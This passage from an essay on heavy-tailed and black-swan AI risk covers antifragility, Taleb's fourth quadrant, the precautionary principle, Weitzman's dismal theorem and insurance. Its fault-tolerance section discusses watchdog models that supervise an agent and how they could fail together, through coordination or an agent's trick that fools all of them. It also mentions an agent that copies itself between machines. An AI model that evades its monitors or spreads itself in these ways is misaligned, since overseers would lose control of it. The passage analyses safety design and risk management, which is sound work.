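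Jin and Lee's best argument is historical. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, then that physical objects could do so, and then that attackers could plant hidden triggers in a model. According to Jin and Lee, the field considered such attacks unlikely or impractical until papers demonstrated them. Users have also often found new ways around chatbots' safeguards within days of an update. This history is good evidence that there will be more surprises, but weaker evidence that there will be catastrophes, because these attacks became known through research rather than disasters.

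Their other reply is that AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, so at least one side must be wrong. But that may be the side that worries too much. Excessive caution could create a large robustness gap, though few people would call the result a catastrophe.

Jin and Lee's practical proposal does not depend on black swans being inevitable. They accept that nobody can avoid every black swan, and want developers to make the average gap shrink as they learn from stress tests and failures. They call a system whose gap shrinks this way "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that benefit from shocks. The gap is hard to measure because nobody knows the true value of the best policy. If developers counted only the gaps they had discovered, the average could fall during quiet years even if a serious flaw remained.

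### Shifting the burden of proof

A warning can be useful without measuring anything. A critic who wants to delay a product normally has to describe how it might fail. But if the developer accepts that the worst failure may be one nobody has described, the developer has to explain why such a failure would be tolerable.

Some recommendations for handling unidentified risks do not require a probability. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* says that lists of AI risks will most likely omit some, including "so-called black swans", and argues that developers of the most advanced models need internal auditors. *Covid-19*, a paper on insurance, quotes advice that firms facing risks they cannot identify should limit their debts and hold enough capital to absorb a loss.

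An editorial from AIChE, the chemical engineers' institute, goes further: it treats probabilities as irrelevant for the highest-impact events and calls for safeguards wherever a catastrophe is possible. This is too strong if "possible" includes anything a person can imagine, because no company could afford to guard against all of it.

*Out of sight but still in mind* supports the more moderate rule of judging how much knowledge lies behind each probability. An airline with records of millions of flights and a developer guessing in a meeting might both estimate a risk at 1 in 100,000. The airline has reason to trust its figure, but the developer should not dismiss a possible disaster based on a guess.

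The burden must also be possible to meet. A developer can show that an agent has no access to a bank's payment system, but cannot prove that a list of failures is complete. The FAIR Institute suggests replacing talk of black swans with two conditions that an auditor could check. A risk is "unstable" if a loss is improbable but nothing is in place to prevent it, as when a database administrator has unmonitored access to personal information. It is "fragile" if there is only one control, with no backup.

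A hospital that rejects a diagnostic program because it may have unlisted failures keeps its existing procedures, which may have unlisted failures too. The burden of proof should fall on the program's developer only if the program could plausibly do much more harm than those procedures, for instance by making the same mistake in thousands of hospitals at once.

### What would show the warning to be wrong

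A warning can be tested if it includes a rate or a deadline. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of an unforeseen AI failure costing more than $1 billion at 20%, and another puts it at 1%. Someone who initially finds the two estimates equally plausible should put the probability that the first analyst is right at 26% after five years without such a failure, and at 11% after ten.

A warning that developers overlook important failures needs a different test. Before each release, developers could list the failures they think possible, with a probability for each, and deposit the list with an outside body. If nearly all the later harm came from listed failures, at about the predicted rates, the warning would be wrong about those developers. If they gave each of 100 independent failures a 1% chance and five or more happened, they were probably overconfident, because accurate forecasts would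 lead to that result only about once in 300 tries. The test would take a long time if harm is heavy-tailed, since one unlisted failure could do more harm than all the listed ones combined.

A developer can sometimes refute a warning about black swans without forecasting any failures, by showing that the system can do only limited harm. A program that tags holiday photos may fail in ways nobody has imagined, but it can only mislabel pictures. This argument holds only while people use the tags to find their photos, and the developer would need a new one if the police began using them to identify suspects.

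## Choosing safeguards when the tail cannot be estimated

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) advises people who cannot estimate the far tail of a risk to limit their possible losses instead of trying to forecast them.

### The fourth quadrant

Taleb's essay sorts decisions by whether the size of an event matters or only its occurrence, and by whether the sizes have a thin or a heavy tail. The examples in the table are about AI.

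| | Only whether it happens matters | Its size matters too |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tail** | Will the program tag this photo correctly? | How much staff time will wrong tags waste this year? |
| **Heavy or unknown tail** | Will any AI failure this year cost more than $1 billion? | How much money should a company hold against its agents' failures? |

The bottom right cell is the fourth quadrant. In the other three, Taleb recommends using the best model available. In the fourth, he thinks having no model is better than using just any model. He also treats every unknown distribution as heavy-tailed when making decisions.

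Decisions in the fourth quadrant depend on how large an event is, as well as whether it happens. *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) gives the example of the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which foresaw a credit crisis but misjudged its extent and needed a rescue. The paper also reports more than 40,000 estimates of the tail index α from economic data, with an average error above 1. Even a smaller error can change the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than a factor of ten.

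Nobody can change the distribution, so Taleb recommends changing the exposure. An investor who keeps 90% of a portfolio in government bills and puts 10% into risky shares can lose at most about 10% of it.

The table applies a cap to System B from the earlier comparison, whose failures each cost at least 10 units.

| Tail index | Mean cost of a failure, no cap | Mean cost if no failure can cost more than 1,000 |
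|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 30 | 28 |
| α = 1.1 | 110 | 47 |
| α = 1 | infinite | 56 |
| α = 0.8 | infinite | 86 |

A developer who doesn't know which row is right can't tell whether the mean cost without the cap is 30 or infinite. The cap reduces the gap between the highest and lowest means to a factor of about three, so the developer can budget for the highest.

A cap works only if it limits the harm itself. A spending limit on an AI agent does this, but a contract that limits the developer's liability leaves customers to bear the rest. Taleb makes a similar complaint about bankers who kept their bonuses from good years while taxpayers paid for the crash. A cap on each loss may also do little to limit the total, as in the earlier reinsurer example.

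Some harms are hard to cap. A company can cut off an agent's access to a bank account, but it cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

Safeguards also cost money. Taleb compares spare capacity, such as idle capital or a second kidney, to a financial option that people pay for and may need to survive, but the comparison doesn't show how much to pay.

### The precautionary principle

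*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Taleb and four co-authors, proposes an answer for the most extreme cases. Precautionary principles generally call for holding back from an action that might do serious harm, even without proof that it would. This version applies only to harm that is ruinous, meaning total and irreversible, and that can spread through a whole system. Anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of such harm must first show with near-certainty that it is safe. Ordinary risk management is enough for everything else.

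The authors argue that small risks of ruin add up. If each action has probability p of causing ruin, then

P(surviving n actions) = (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 1,000, the chance of surviving 1,000 such actions is 37%. The benefits of the earlier actions cannot make up for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to enjoy them.

The formula assumes the risk stays the same every year. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the chance that ruin ever happens is only about 2%. So the argument is much stronger against a permanent risk than against one that people are learning to control.

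The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already objected to broad precautionary principles in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation carries risks too, so a principle that forbids every risky action also forbids regulating. Taleb and his co-authors avoid most of this objection by limiting their principle to risks of ruin, such as the destruction of humanity, so it doesn't forbid ordinary risks like crossing a road.

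It is still hard to agree on which actions belong in that small class. "The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" includes genetically modified crops, because modified genes can spread, but leaves out nuclear power, on the grounds that harm from an accident would stay local. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Defenders of the principle can reply that this finding doesn't make it nearly certain that the crops won't cause a rare global disaster, but then it is unclear what evidence would be enough.

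For AI, the principle might apply to an agent that could copy itself between machines faster than anyone could remove it, but it would not apply to a chatbot that invents a refund policy.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached an even more extreme result, his dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The theorem concerns how much people should give up now to have a little more after a possible disaster.

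1. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's. Poorer people value an extra dollar more, and economists often write its value as C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk.
2. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how spread out the curve is.
3. People have to estimate the spread from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible gives a distribution with power-law tails.
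4. The expected value of an extra future dollar, which is the average of C^(−η), is then infinite.

To see why, let η be 2 and suppose that consumption might fall by a factor of 10ᵏ. Let the probability of this be 1% divided by k⁴ in the power-law case and 10^(−2k²) in the thin-tailed case. Both give a 1% chance of a tenfold fall (k = 1).

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value, power law | Probability × value, thin tail |
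|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| a hundredth | 10,000 | 6 | 0.0001 |
| a thousandth | 1 million | 123 | 10^−12 |
| a ten-thousandth | 100 million | 3,906 | 10^−24 |

The expected value is the sum of the column. The entries in the power-law column keep growing, so their sum is infinite. Yet k has a tail index of 3 in this example, so its mean and variance are finite. The theorem doesn't require an especially heavy tail, because the value of a dollar rises exponentially with k.

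Taken literally, the result implies that people should sacrifice almost everything today, which Weitzman didn't recommend. He made the answer finite by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, but showed that the answer then depended heavily on that limit, which nobody knows. He concluded that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable for such risks. He also named runaway computer systems among other possible catastrophes, though he worried more about the climate.

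William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. This implies that people would pay any amount to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid, which they don't. The tail must also be heavy enough, and society must be unable to learn of the danger and act in time. If warming proved worse than expected, governments could still cut emissions.

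The last condition matters most for AI. If harm builds up slowly and developers can switch the system off, they can learn and respond as Nordhaus describes. They may not have that chance if the first serious failure is one they cannot recover from.

### When both choices have heavy tails

An infinite expected loss cannot justify every precaution against AI, because the same argument would justify every precaution against asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and nobody can spend everything on each of these risks.

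A precaution may also have heavy-tailed losses. For example, delaying an AI model could delay new vaccines, leaving people exposed for longer to pandemics, for which Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail index below 1. If releasing the model and delaying it both have infinite expected losses, the difference between them is undefined.

A cap on the losses makes the comparison possible, but the result may depend on the probabilities of disaster rather than the size of the tail. Suppose that losses from a disaster have α = 0.5 and the same cap whether release or delay causes it, but release has a 2% chance of causing one and delay has a 1% chance. Release then has twice the expected loss, whatever the cap is.

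Now suppose that disasters from release and from delay are equally likely, but α is 0.5 for release and 0.6 for delay. If the minimum loss is 1 and losses are capped at a billion, the average loss from a release disaster is about six times that from a delay disaster. But with the Hill estimator, it would take about 230 extreme losses of each kind to tell the two values of α apart with 95% confidence.

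Uncertainty about the tail is therefore not enough on its own to justify every precaution. There must also be some reason to think that one choice makes disaster more likely or harder to reverse. For example, a developer can still publish a model's weights after a month's delay, but cannot take them back once they are published. This favours a short delay even without an estimate of the tail, though a delay of many years could also do lasting harm.

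### Fault tolerance

*Safety Cases* proposes designing AI systems so that no single failure is catastrophic. In one example, watchdog models supervise an agent, and three models have to misbehave before a catastrophe can happen. Developers would measure how often each model fails and argue that the failures will not coincide.

Suppose each of the three fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on

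0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one input in a billion

But if 1% of the agent's failures come from inputs that also fool both watchdogs, all three fail together on at least one input in 100,000. That is 10,000 times as often. Adding another watchdog that the same inputs can fool would not help.

*Safety Cases* recognises that watchdogs can fail together, since the models might coordinate or the agent might find a trick that works on every watchdog. It proposes listing the possible causes of correlated failure and showing that each is unlikely, but this leaves out any cause nobody has thought of.

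Testing the models together can reveal some of these causes. If the joint failure rate were one in 100,000, a million random tests would probably find about ten joint failures. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a joint failure. The watchdogs are still useful in this example because they make a disaster about a hundred times rarer than the agent's own failures.

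### Learning from controlled failures

Jin and Lee want developers to make AI systems antifragile by provoking failures in simulations or on a small scale, where people can recover from them, and by continuing to do so after release. They treat any claim that a system has passed "*the*" robustness test as a warning sign.

In a recent example from software security, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access in April 2026 to its Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in software. Mozilla used it on the Firefox browser and released 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Trout and colleagues.

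Trout and colleagues also describe how American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential records of malpractice claims and used them to improve safety practices. Deaths fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many people consider the project a major cause. Each accident was terrible for one patient but did not threaten the profession, which could learn from it.

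The method fails if the first disaster is too large to recover from. Jin and Lee concede that designing antifragile systems is still an open problem when catastrophic mistakes are rare and developers get little feedback. They also warn that publishing a newly found flaw can help attackers before anyone fixes it.

Small failures may also have different causes from large ones, as in the story of the fire insurance company. Taleb scorns stress tests based on past crises, because a crisis in the fourth quadrant has no typical size. Across 43 economic variables, he found that ordinary movements in one period predicted those in the next, but extreme movements did not. A stress test can still show developers how a system fails, even if it can't show how bad the worst failure would be.

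### Preparing through law

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, doubts that companies will adopt enough safeguards voluntarily, because they do not pay for harm that is spread across society. Kolt's examples of the danger include drug discovery tools that can also design chemical weapons. The article proposes "algorithmic preparedness", with five principles for regulators: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and risk recalibration.

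Kolt criticised proposals such as the EU AI Act for concentrating on immediate risks. The Act does require reports of serious incidents from companies that use AI for high-risk purposes and from providers of general-purpose models. Trout and colleagues note that much of this information will go only to the authorities.

Black swans are hard to predict under the definition Kolt takes from Taleb, so trying to anticipate them is an awkward response. But Kolt's examples include the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, and people had warned of both kinds of disaster. Regulators can prepare for dangers that companies know about but dismiss. For dangers nobody has listed, they need more general measures, such as requiring a tested way to shut a system down.

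### Insurance and the limits of pooling

Insurers normally manage risk by pooling it. If losses are independent and have finite variance, fluctuations in the total loss from n policies grow like the square root of n, while premiums grow in proportion to n. The reserve needed per policy therefore shrinks as the insurer sells more policies. If the tail index α is below 2, the fluctuations grow like n^(1/α) instead.

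| Distribution of losses | Reserve needed per policy with 10,000 policies, compared with 100 |
|---|---|
| Finite variance | a tenth |
| α = 1.5 | about a fifth |
| α = 1.1 | about two-thirds |
| α = 1 | about the same |
| α = 0.8 | about three times as much |

Trout and colleagues explain that if one loss can exceed all the others combined, each new insurance policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums. They do not claim that AI losses are this heavy-tailed yet.

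A limit on each policy makes the variance finite, but pooling still fails if many customers have losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. If the correlation between any two customers' losses is 0.1, the reserve per policy stays above about 32% of what a single policy would need, no matter how many policies the insurer sells.

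Insurers have started to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, filed generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own. According to Trout and colleagues, US regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusions. The standard definition of generative AI covers any machine learning system that can create content or responses, so the exclusions apply equally to a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that moves money.

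A few specialist insurers now sell explicit cover for AI failures such as invented answers and leaked data. The highest limits are $50 million, a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest users will want. Trout and colleagues describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

Under one proposal, insurers would exclude failures of the underlying models for now, since one flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers. This protects the insurance pool, but it leaves customers without cover for the failures they are least able to prevent. Without detailed logs, it may also be impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused a loss.

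Exclusions can do wider damage if insurers introduce them suddenly. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Banks required this cover for their loans, so large construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none beyond that. For larger catastrophes, they suggest combining several sources of money, including a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers and a government guarantee. They base this on American nuclear power, where ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

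A mutual insurer would have few members, and one disaster could threaten all of them. A government guarantee can also encourage companies to take more risks, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American guarantee for terrorism insurance has done so. They want AI companies to accept security and transparency rules in return for a guarantee, and perhaps to pay for it.

No payment could compensate for human extinction, and Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against it. They suggest that insuring against smaller disasters with related causes could still help, because insurers would then have a financial reason to make developers prevent them.
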